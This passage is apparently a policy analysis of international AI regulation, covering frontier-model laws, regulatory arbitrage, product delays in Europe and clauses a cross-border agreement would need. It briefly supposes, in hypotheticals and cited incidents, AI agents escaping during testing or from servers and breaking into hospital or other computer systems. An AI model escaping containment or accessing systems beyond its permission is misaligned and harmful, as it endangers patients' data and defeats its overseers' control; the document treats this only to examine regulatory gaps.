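| EU: AI Act | providers of general-purpose models | supply in the EU; strictest duties above 10^25 FLOP | evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | any provider supplying the EU |
| California: SB 53 | frontier developers, mainly large ones | training above 10^26 FLOP | publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | no requirement that the developer be Californian |
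| New York: RAISE Act (from 2027) | large frontier developers | frontier model with a link to the state | similar to California, with faster reporting | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | developers elsewhere whose models operate in New York |
| Illinois: AI therapy law | anyone offering therapy | offer to people in Illinois | leave therapy to licensed professionals | $10,000 per violation | companies elsewhere that serve Illinois |
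| Japan: AI Promotion Act | businesses that develop, supply or use AI | business activity involving AI | cooperate with government policy | none | no exclusion of foreign companies |
| United Kingdom: Online Safety Act | online services, including some chatbots | significant number of British users, or Britain as a target market | reduce illegal content and harm to children | 10% of revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | services abroad with British users |
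| Canada: AI and Data Act (lapsed) | companies behind high-impact systems | international or interprovincial trade | assess and reduce risks | 5% of revenue or C$25 million, whichever is higher | would have covered trade into Canada |
| Australia: planned law | companies whose agents cause incidents | an incident | report it | heavy, amount still open | still open |

### Where the duties overlap, and where they are missing

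None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Under both the European and the American laws, developers assess their own risks, document the results and report what goes wrong. The authorities can then check this work, and the EU has by far the strongest powers to do so. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest European fine would be several hundred times the largest Californian one.

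Most of the differences between the laws are inconvenient but don't stop a company from complying with all of them. A company that has to report an incident within 72 hours in New York, five days in the EU and 15 days in California can report it everywhere within 72 hours. It can also write one safety framework that satisfies the strictest rule. California allows developers to meet its reporting duty through an equivalent federal rule, if the state's emergency office approves one. It has no such arrangement for foreign rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office doesn't meet that duty.

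These laws leave serious gaps. Suppose an American developer's unreleased agent escapes during a test, breaks into a Canadian hospital's computers and copies some records, but hurts nobody. The EU's AI Act probably doesn't apply, because the model isn't on the European market. The event probably doesn't meet California's definition of an incident either. The hospital would have duties under Canadian privacy law once it noticed the breach, but the developer, which might know weeks earlier, would have no clear duty to tell anyone. Ordinary hacking laws don't help much, because they generally apply only when a person meant to gain access.

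A true conflict between EU and American rules could arise over access to models. The EU's AI Office can demand access to evaluate a model on sale in Europe, and a thorough evaluation may require a version with its safeguards switched off. The American government has already cut foreigners off from some models and asked developers to withhold others from British testers. If it forbade a developer to share a version without safeguards with Europeans, the developer might have to take the model off the EU market to obey both sides.

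## Would AI companies move to escape regulation?

A company that dislikes an AI rule can move its headquarters, staff or computers somewhere with weaker rules. It can stay where it is and keep a product out of the strict market, as a developer does when it takes a model off sale in the EU. Or it can stay, keep selling and lobby for a weaker rule. Arguments about AI rules often confuse relocating with withholding a product. Regulatory arbitrage means relocating a company or an activity to escape a rule, and it worries governments most because the company may keep all its customers.

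The leading developers have often withheld products and lobbied, but there is no clear case of one relocating because of an AI safety rule. Most have little reason to move, because they are American and the United States has no binding federal rules on frontier models. Relocation would become a more serious question if Washington passed a strict law. Regulation also matters for new companies and data centres, whose owners have yet to choose a location.

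### What could move, and how fast

An AI company consists of several things that move at very different speeds. The times below are rough estimates.

| | What holds it in place | How fast it could move |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | taxes, investors | months |
| Staff | homes, visas, good jobs nearby | months for a new office, years for a whole research team |
| Training runs | chips, power, long contracts, export licences | weeks if a suitable data centre has room, years if not |
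| Stored weights | security, export controls | minutes |
| Internal use | chips to run the model | days, if chips are free |
| Sales | customers | the company can only give them up |

Moving a company's legal seat is mostly paperwork, although American tax law still treats many companies that move abroad as American. Moving does little to avoid the EU's AI Act, which also covers foreign suppliers. Investors may object as well. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares worth more than $100 billion to the public, according to a New York Times report cited in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A company preparing such a sale would not want to have to justify a move abroad to shareholders.

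Staff are harder to move. Frontier researchers are concentrated around San Francisco and London, and many of those who didn't want to go could find a job at a nearby rival. Governments can unintentionally make researchers more willing to leave. In June 2026, the American government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. Its directive also covered the company's own foreign employees, even those inside the United States, according to a company statement quoted in CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026). Losing access to the models they work on gives researchers a much stronger reason to leave a country than a duty to report incidents does.

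Training runs depend on chips and power, which developers reserve years ahead. Common Dreams notes that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The company would therefore still owe more than $400 billion if it moved. Some suppliers might let it spend that money in another country, but they would need spare data centre capacity there.

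The Gulf is the most plausible destination because it has cheap energy and governments that want the business. But the chips for the planned one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi need American export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed two Gulf companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, with conditions on security and reporting. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips draw about 70 megawatts, or 7% of the campus's planned power. A developer that moved its training there to escape American rules would still need US permission to equip the rest of the campus. The US would have less control if Chinese chips became good and plentiful enough to replace Nvidia's.

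A developer could move a model's weights abroad quickly. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about eleven minutes. The only obstacles are law and security. The June directive showed that the US government is willing to treat a foreigner's use of a model as an export, so an American developer that sent its best weights abroad without permission would be taking a large legal risk.

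Companies' internal use of their own models is the activity most likely to move out of regulators' reach. It needs chips but no customers, so a company could sell a well-tested model in Paris while its researchers used an untested successor on servers in a country with no AI rules. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume internal models fall outside the EU's AI Act, although a model used only for research outside Europe probably does.

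### The race to the bottom

Suppose two countries want developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, but also want the jobs and tax revenue that developers bring. One drops its testing rule to attract a developer. The other fears losing its own developers and drops its rule too. Neither ends up with an advantage, and both have less safety than they wanted. This can happen even if no company moves, because the fear that one might is enough to make a government drop its rule.

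The argument holds only if several things are true. Moving has to cost the company less than the rule does. The rule has to depend on where the company or its computers are, so that the company can escape it by moving. Governments also have to believe the threat and want the business enough to give up some safety for it.

Corporate tax fits this description well. The average statutory rate worldwide fell by more than half between 1985 and 2018, and *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2018) argues that a key reason was companies booking their profits in low-tax countries. Governments found it hard to tax profits that companies would move abroad, so a growing number stopped trying to tax them.

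In AI the signs are mixed. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, suggest that President Trump's January 2025 order withdrawing his predecessor's AI safety measures may have invited companies to move operations to the United States. The EU then postponed its rules for high-risk uses. The technical standards were late, but competition with the United States was also part of the debate. In *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), the Spanish research institute Funcas warned before the delay that postponing the rules would weaken the EU's credibility as a rule-setter without giving it the scale, capital or technological autonomy to compete.

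Governments have on the whole not weakened the rules that bother frontier developers most, though a race to the bottom in frontier safety should have led them to do so by now. The EU kept its duties on the most capable models on schedule. California, New York and Australia have passed or announced new rules for developers. Most of the companies covered by California's rules were already in the state and could have threatened to leave.

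### The Brussels effect

Strict rules can also spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two. Apple, for example, switched to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's work to the AI Act when it was still a proposal. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change products they sell elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. They listed five conditions that make the de facto effect more likely:

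- The market is large, and multinational companies serve it.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere. Otherwise there is nothing to spread.
- Its regulators have the expertise to write good rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or somewhat worse.
- Making a second, non-compliant version for the rest of the world costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

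The EU clearly meets the first two conditions for frontier models. Regulatory capacity is less certain, because the AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. Demand probably remains strong, since a European bank that wants a frontier model can't easily find a supplier outside the act's reach.

Whether the fifth condition holds depends on what a rule requires. No developer will pay to train a frontier model twice, so a risk assessment that changes how a company trains its model changes the model for everyone. Security requirements also apply across markets, because thieves could steal the weights of any version. But a developer can switch a feature off for European users, or launch it there three months late, at almost no cost. Siegmann and Anderljung call the expensive case "early forking", in which a company has to change something fundamental early in development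 and then maintain two products in parallel.

They tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the act. They expected the de facto effect mostly for high-risk systems such as medical devices, but thought developers of foundation models might also build in compliance so that their customers' products met EU rules by default. The proposal had no specific duties for such models at that time, and it later changed a great deal.

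Some evidence supports the de jure forecast. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares US state bills with the EU's act and finds that they broadly agree on what frontier regulation should look like, but not on key definitions or on whom it should cover. California's law, like the EU's code, requires a safety framework, but the states may have reached the same idea on their own or taken it from the companies, several of which had already published such frameworks.

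Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU will set the world's AI rules. They expect governments to keep control of what they consider strategic, such as compute and training data, and to cooperate only where the benefits are clear. Their evidence includes Meta and Apple delaying AI products in Europe. These delays show that a company can treat Europe differently, but European rules may still bind the products that are on sale there.

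The Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, matters less for relocation than its fame suggests. A rule on sales in Europe can stop a company from gaining by moving, even if the company follows the rule only there. Worldwide compliance matters for safety, because an AI agent that escapes from a server in Texas could attack a hospital in Lyon even if the version sold in France had passed every test.

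### Companies that neither comply nor leave

In Lancieri and colleagues' model, a government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion. A company that finds the rules too costly can also withdraw from the market. In many real cases, some companies comply, others partly evade, and the regulator lacks the staff or the will to do much about it.

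On the first day of EU enforcement, developers were still in the European market and had done part of what the law required. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that AIAL, a research group in Ireland, found 39 of the training data summaries that developers must publish. Most providers said they had used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, but didn't state which version, so readers couldn't work out which pages the training data contained.

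The companies can also capture the regulator, so that the rules come to reflect what the companies want. Lancieri and colleagues give Ireland's privacy authority as an example and say that Mistral has partly captured the EU as well. In 2023, Mistral lobbied against binding rules for foundation models, and the French government took a similar position. The final AI Act kept those rules in a lighter form, so Mistral's success was partial at most.

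*AI regulation* (2025), the academic article behind the model, describes a trade-off. Companies can exploit differences between countries' rules if governments tolerate them. Arbitrage becomes harder if every government insists on its own rules at its borders, but companies then have to build separate products and everyone pays more. According to the article, this may push countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules. The model doesn't estimate these costs, so it can't predict what a given company will do.

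### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer has $30 billion in annual sales, 45% of it in a group of countries that adopt a common safety rule. Its profit is 20% of sales, or $6 billion. Complying with the rule costs $0.3 billion a year.

If the rule covers only developers located in the member countries, the company can move out, keep all its customers and save $0.3 billion a year in compliance costs. If the move costs $1 billion, it pays for itself in a little over three years. But if moving also interrupts the company's work for a month, the company loses another $0.5 billion in profit, and the move takes five years to pay for itself. So if compliance is cheap, the company may stay even though it could escape the rule by moving.

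If the rule covers everyone who sells in the member countries, moving doesn't help. The company can avoid the rule only by giving up those sales:

lost revenue = 0.45 × $30 billion = $13.5 billion

lost profit = 0.20 × $13.5 billion = $2.7 billion

The company would lose $2.7 billion to save $0.3 billion. It should comply as long as the members account for more than 5% of its $30 billion revenue, because 20% of that 5% is $0.3 billion, the amount it would save by not complying.

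A long delay can change whether a company would move. Suppose a company releases one new model a year, earns its money evenly over the following twelve months, and can't sell old models at all. If required tests delay each release by six months in the member countries, it loses half its profit there. If it has to delay the release everywhere, for instance because the rule requires testing before release in any country, it loses half its profit worldwide.

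| Situation | Annual profit if it complies | Annual profit if it gives up the members' market | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members are 45% of revenue, no delay | $5.7 billion | $3.3 billion | comply |
| The same, with a six-month delay in member countries | $4.35 billion | $3.3 billion | comply |
| The same, with a six-month delay worldwide | $2.7 billion | $3.3 billion | leave the market |
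| Members are only 4% of revenue, no delay | $5.70 billion | $5.76 billion | leave the market |

The company would tolerate a delay of almost eleven months if it applied only in the member countries, but less than five months if it applied worldwide. These limits are underestimates, because real customers would keep paying for last year's model.

The example also understates the cost of leaving. It assumes that the company's costs shrink in line with its sales, but training a model costs the same however many countries it is sold in. Suppose that half of the company's $24 billion in costs is for training and research. Leaving the members' market would then cut revenue by $13.5 billion but costs by only $5.4 billion, turning a $6 billion profit into a $2.1 billion loss. On these figures, compliance would be worthwhile even if the coalition's members accounted for only 2% of the company's revenue.

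Evasion is more tempting. If the only penalty were a fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's maximum, the company would risk $0.9 billion to save $0.3 billion. It would come out ahead on average if its chance of being fined were below one in three. If the regulator can also take the model off the market, $2.7 billion in profit is at stake, and the company should evade only if it thinks it is very unlikely to be caught. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has had this power since August.

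### What happened with tax and pollution

Economists have studied corporate relocation for decades, focusing mostly on moves prompted by taxes and environmental rules. Studies of taxes provide the best evidence on companies that move their legal arrangements but leave their real business where it is.

In the published version of their study, Tørsløv and colleagues estimated that multinational companies shift 36% of their profits to tax havens. American multinationals shift twice as much as others, relative to their foreign earnings. If companies recorded the shifted profits where they earned them, recorded profits in high-tax EU countries would rise by about 20%.

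The study, according to a summary, compared foreign-owned companies with local ones. In tax havens, the subsidiaries of multinationals were far more profitable than local companies, while in other countries they were less profitable. Local companies earned about the same in both kinds of country. The most likely explanation is that multinationals had moved their profits into havens on paper, because if havens were simply good places to do business, local companies there should have done unusually well too.

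The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that favours lower taxes, criticised an earlier version of the estimate, which was close to 40%, arguing that the study confused legitimate tax competition between developed countries with evasion through rogue ones. That distinction matters more for deciding whom to blame than for predicting what AI companies would do, since legal arbitrage would still defeat a safety rule.

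Pollution rules are a better comparison for data centres, because they apply to physical plants. The concern is that factories will move to "pollution havens" with lax rules. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) compared American counties with dirty air, where the Clean Air Act was stricter, with counties with cleaner air. Between 1972 and 1987, the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of that work will have moved to other American counties, so the figure is better evidence of moves within a country than of moves abroad.

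In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, Rema Hanna (2010) found that the Clean Air Act led regulated American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. They did not favour developing countries, where rules are usually laxest. So the law did push some production abroad, but the companies still seem to have chosen places with customers, skills and infrastructure.

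Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier (2005) offered an explanation in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*. For most industries, controlling pollution is a small part of total costs, and the industries that spend the most on it also tend to be the hardest to move. Frontier AI training is similar today, because a data centre is about as hard to move as a steelworks and safety testing costs little compared with chips and power. But a company can move stored model weights, like profits, quickly and without disrupting the rest of its business.

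These studies cover tax and pollution rules that depend on where a company is located, so they are evidence of how companies respond to rules they can escape by moving. None of them covers a product for which a foreign regulator could shut the seller out of a market of 450 million people.

### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin that year and eventually signed the EU's code of practice in full. Altman had only threatened to withdraw a service, not to move the company, which stayed in San Francisco.

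In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, and warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill but signed the lighter SB 53 in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. The warning can't be tested because SB 1047 never became law, but it was easy to make and may have had some influence.

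Trade groups make similar predictions. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, from the app developers' association ACT, claims that "capital and talent will migrate to more innovation-friendly jurisdictions" if the United States copies EU competition rules for technology companies. Claims like this are hard to check because the cheapest way to migrate is to start a company somewhere else. When a founder who would have started a company in Paris starts it in New York, there is no move to observe.

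The most serious talk of relocation in 2026 was about leaving the United States. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that after the June directive, Alexander Pröll, the Austrian state secretary for digitalisation, asked the European Commission to explore bringing Anthropic to the EU. According to Forbes BiH's *Austrija nagovara EU da pruži utočište američkoj AI kompaniji*, his letter offered legal certainty, market access and capital but didn't explain how the move would work, and he admitted that people would doubt it was feasible. StartupCafe's *Austria propune ca UE să găzduiască Anthropic (Claude)* reported that Anthropic had not commented. CounterPunch went further and urged AI companies to find governments that would promise not to interfere with them at all.

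Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. That is far too little time to move a frontier developer, and the export powers behind the directive could probably have stopped Anthropic from taking its models to Vienna anyway. But Pröll's offer suggests that some companies might one day move to a stricter jurisdiction if it were also more predictable.

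### Products delayed or withheld in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% came out later in the EU than in the United States, or never came out there. The figure for the United Kingdom was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% for the EU and 15% for the United Kingdom.

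The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of compute or missing language support. The main regulatory cause was data protection law, especially rules on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

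The companies give somewhat different reasons. Kroet reported that they most often cite the EU's digital competition law, the AI Act or data protection rules, depending on the product. A company's explanation is one of the few public sources on why it delayed a release, but the company has an incentive to blame a law it wants changed. So even the figure of 56 may be a little high.

The individual cases are mostly about personal data or social media:

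- Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU in December 2023, five months after the United States, probably because of privacy concerns, according to an earlier article by Kroet.
- Google's Gemini reached Europe late, and YouTube's Gemini features were at first only available in the United States, as CEPA, an American think tank, described.
- In 2024 Meta sent Europeans more than two billion notices that it would train its AI on their public posts unless they objected. Ireland's privacy regulator intervened, and Meta paused the plan. It then kept a new model that could handle images out of Europe.
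- OpenAI brought a voice feature for ChatGPT to the EU in October 2024, some weeks after the United States. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, thought the legal reasons for the delay were somewhat unclear.

The delays have rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. The United Kingdom never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a common index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could use it from the first day.

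The United Kingdom is a useful comparison because its data protection law is still broadly similar to the EU's. GovAI attributes the difference in delays to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to explain how it applied to language models. If that is right, an allied government could reduce delays considerably by answering companies' questions faster, without changing its rules.

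Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model came late to either market. But the dataset ends before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for frontier models, and the researchers warned that enforcement might still create barriers (Figueiredo 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*). The study has not been peer reviewed, and it weights all releases equally, so a minor model that never reached Europe counts as much as a flagship.

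In 2026 the larger obstacle to European access came from the United States. Developers gave some of their strongest models only to selected organisations, and the June directive followed. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now keep more frontier AI out of Europe than European regulation does.

### Lobbying from where they are

Trying to change a rule usually costs a company less than moving to escape it. The hypothetical developer would save $0.3 billion for each year without the rule, so the expected savings from a $30 million campaign exceed its cost if it has a better than one-in-ten chance of delaying the rule by a year. A company can threaten to relocate as part of such a campaign, and the threat may work even if the company would never move.

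AI companies may lobby for some rules as well as against others. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and independent testing while both companies were preparing to sell shares. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought the companies were also trying to set the terms of their own oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as military uses of AI. Anthropic replied, correctly, that it had been asking for regulation for years.

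Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill that shows what sort of regulation it wants. Under the bill, an American court could suspend a model only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for a suspension, and no other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to The News International.

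The draft would create a power to stop a model, which federal law doesn't clearly provide today, and would cover internal use, which most existing rules handle badly. Its threshold would be very high. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, would not meet it, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. If Congress passed the draft, Anthropic could escape several state rules without leaving San Francisco.

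## What would an agreement have to cover to stop companies relocating?

A rule that covers every company selling in a large market already removes most of the reason to move headquarters. It does little to stop companies from moving activities they can relocate without losing customers, above all training, internal use and the publication of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, lists regulatory arbitrage among the problems that are harder to solve without international coordination. It also warns that coordination limits sovereignty, leaves less room for experiments and can take years to negotiate. So it makes sense to include only clauses that block a realistic way of avoiding the rules, and there are about nine of these. "Members" below means the states that join.

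### 1. A shared trigger

Members would have to agree on which models to cover. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's compute threshold but below California's, and a developer can plan a training run to fall within such a gap. The thresholds in proposals for a worldwide treaty differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that give figures would ban training runs above limits that vary a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

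A rule triggered by compute, capability or revenue alone would miss some models. A compute threshold misses models made capable by better methods or by further training that uses little compute. Nobody can tell whether a model meets a capability threshold until it is tested, so a developer could avoid the rule by not testing. A revenue threshold misses models that companies keep to themselves, because those models bring in no revenue. A workable trigger would cover any model above a compute threshold, plus any model below it that scores above a set level on an agreed test. It would also add up compute across every company in a group and every stage of training, so that companies could not stay below the threshold by splitting their runs.

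Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that regulators would have to keep adjusting a compute threshold as methods improve. If each change needs a vote in every member's parliament, the threshold will soon be out of date.

### 2. Market-access conditions

Like the EU's AI Act, the common rules would apply to anyone who sells a covered model in a member state, so a company couldn't avoid them by moving its headquarters.

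Companies can still structure their work to get around such a rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which looks for legal ways to avoid the act, notes that a company could put a human decision-maker between the AI and the European customer. If a recruiter in Toronto reads a model's ranking of candidates and then sends her own list to the employer in Paris, it is debatable whether that list is still the output of an AI system. Members could instead apply the rule whenever a covered model did a substantial part of the work, but this would lead to many arguments about what counts as "substantial".

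Trager and colleagues would go much further and let members ban goods whose supply chains contain AI from states that don't meet the standard. But a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a chatbot to design a pump, so such a ban is only practical for products in which the model is the main component. Even the narrower rule would hurt members' own customers, who lose the product if a company leaves rather than comply.

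### 3. Duties on the whole corporate group

Rules that apply only to models sold in member states would not cover training or internal use by a subsidiary abroad. To cover these, the agreement would have to apply to a whole corporate group if any part of it sells a covered model in a member state, and include models the group never sells. California does this on a small scale by requiring developers to submit summaries of risks from internal use.

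Ownership alone is an unreliable test of which laboratories belong to a corporate group. Microsoft, for example, has had broad rights to OpenAI's models for years without owning a majority of the company. The clause should therefore also count any laboratory whose computing the group pays for or whose models it has the right to use.

This is probably the most politically difficult clause. Members would be regulating what a foreign company does on foreign soil. The host government may forbid the company to hand over its records, and members can't send inspectors without that government's consent. Their only options would be to fine the group's local branch or close their market to the company.

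### 4. Cloud customers and chips

A company with no customers in the member states can ignore a threat to shut it out of their markets, but it still needs chips. Trager and colleagues propose licences for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Operators would have to account for the chips they buy, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models. If these rules applied to members' cloud companies worldwide, a developer couldn't escape them by renting an Amazon or Microsoft data centre in a non-member state. It could still split a training run among several providers, so the reports need to go to one office that combines them.

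Few of the treaty proposals deal with this. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two include identity checks on cloud customers and only one restricts outsiders' access to cloud computing.

Export conditions would cover developers that buy their own chips. The supply of AI chips depends on TSMC, ASML and the only three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). A handful of governments could therefore insist that chips go only to places where the rules apply, but South Korea and Taiwan would have to be among them, and neither belongs to the G7 or the Five Eyes. These governments could copy the existing export-control groups for missiles and chemicals, whose "no undercut" policy is meant to stop a buyer refused by one member from getting the goods from another. The drawbacks are that exporters would lose sales and refused buyers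 would have more reason to buy Chinese chips.

### 5. Open-weight releases from outside

A developer in a non-member state can publish a model's weights for free, and people in London or Toronto will have copies within hours. No clause can stop this, because the developer may have no sales to lose if members ban the model, and nobody can search every hard disk for copies.

Members can still put duties on the businesses that make an open model convenient to use, such as sites that host the files, cloud companies that run it for customers and firms that build it into products. Whoever first offers the model commercially in a member state would have to test it or show that another member has done so. A small firm that only wanted a free model could easily spend more on these tests than its product is worth. It would be cheaper overall for the members' AI safety institutes to test the most popular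 open models and publish the results. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by some months, so the testers would at least know what to look for.

### 6. A common minimum with mutual recognition

Without a common minimum standard, companies could get tested in whichever member country had the most lenient testers. Even if members solve the technical problems of recognising one another's tests, they still face the legal question of whether a country may demand more than the minimum. If France may block a model that passed in Canada, companies face separate rules again, but if it may not, it has to accept the judgement of the laxest regulator in the group. A reasonable compromise is for members to accept one another's test results but decide for themselves whether a model may be sold.

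Any minimum will probably exempt defence and national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that such exclusions recur across the countries' AI frameworks, and that the rules that apply instead are often unpublished. A developer could then avoid the minimum by doing its riskiest work under contract to a defence ministry. Members could narrow this gap by exempting military uses rather than whole models, so that a model used by both soldiers and civilians stays covered.

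### 7. Incident reporting between states

A developer with offices in five countries may prefer to report an incident only where the law is weakest. Members would need to set a single reporting deadline, such as New York's 72 hours, and require whichever authority receives a report to pass it to the countries where the harm occurred. Under those rules, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by mid-August 2026, almost four weeks before it did.

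Reports like these can help future attackers, and companies will put less in them if they expect leaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a similar problem when governments give it secret intelligence. According to Trager and colleagues, it lets only a few staff see such material, has staff sign non-disclosure agreements and punishes breaches.

### 8. Liability for cross-border harm

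A company might run its most dangerous model in a subsidiary with no assets, so that victims who sue can't collect damages. Trager and colleagues add that in the United States, victims may find it difficult even to establish a right to sue over many AI harms. Member countries could let people sue where the harm happened, enforce one another's court judgments, and make the parent company pay if the subsidiary can't.

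None of this reaches a company with no assets in any member state, but compulsory insurance would. Under a 1992 convention on oil pollution, for example, large tankers need proof of insurance to use the members' ports, whatever flag they fly. But insurers have very little data on how often AI agents break into computer systems, so they might charge very high premiums or exclude the worst cases. Governments also find liability hard to agree on. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025.

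### 9. Treatment of non-members

The clauses so far apply to individual companies, but Trager and colleagues propose certifying whole countries, which they call jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states whose laws and regulators meet them. National regulators would still supervise the companies, partly to keep international staff from learning, and perhaps leaking, how the best models work. Certified states would refuse to import AI products from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell them chips.

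The cleverest part of the proposal is an optional rule that a state must impose these restrictions itself to be certified. Punishing an outsider normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to the others. Under this rule, the restrictions are the default and removing them takes effort. The proposal's weak point, as Trager and colleagues concede, is that the departure of a few large markets could lead others to leave in turn.

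Certification also treats a careful company in a lax country the same as a reckless one. Members could soften this by letting a company from an uncertified state qualify on its own if it accepts tests and inspections by a member's regulator. That would reduce the pressure on the company's government, but it would be fairer and easier to defend in trade law.

### Four precedents and where they leaked

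**Aviation.** The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates other countries' aviation regulators, not their airlines. If a regulator falls short of international standards, its country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. Mexico was rated below standard for more than two years from 2021. The rating puts pressure on a government by restricting its country's airlines. Countries that struggle to meet the standards can get help. After an international audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, for instance, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz staff.

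The worst failure in this system came from its strongest regulator, the FAA. It left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and other countries relied on its approval. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An allied AI agreement would depend even more on an American regulator's judgement of American companies.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, relies on peer review and publicity. Experts from other countries examine each country's controls, and according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, the country has to prove that they work. A country with serious gaps that has promised to fix them goes on the "grey list". Listing makes banks wary, though it doesn't forbid any transactions. Verastegui Lira (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimates that it reduces banking and capital inflows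 by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, and that countries recover only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a model for AI, but countries mostly responded to FATF pressure by passing laws. FATF (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% in 2012. Yet 97% of the 120 countries assessed were still rated low or moderate on how well banks, lawyers and other private firms prevented money laundering, and the FATF complained of a "tick box" approach. The FATF has also been lenient with big countries. No G7 member has ever been on its grey list, although it rated American rules on company ownership non-compliant in 2016. A list for AI could easily produce the same result, with dozens of new AI laws and very few regulators able to test a model.

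The global minimum tax is the closest precedent, because it was designed to stop companies from gaining by moving. According to PKF's *Pillar Two US Side-by-Side*, groups with revenue of at least €750 million are supposed to pay at least 15% in every country where they operate. Suppose a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. That country can top up its own tax to 15%. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country collects the missing €10 million, and if the home country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. The low-tax country therefore has little to gain from keeping its rate low, since another country will collect the difference. An equivalent AI agreement would let any member country where a developer does business supervise it if neither the host state nor the home state does.

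In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from both back-up rules, on the grounds that US law already taxes their profits robustly, and the wider group of countries followed in January 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, mentions a proposed American law on retaliatory taxes as part of the background. The exempt groups still pay the top-up taxes that host countries levy themselves. As of 5 January 2026, no other country had the same exemption, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026). The OECD will review the arrangement by 2029, which leaves companies time to use it. Nearly all the leading AI developers in the allied countries have American parents, so a similar exemption in an AI agreement would exclude nearly all of them.

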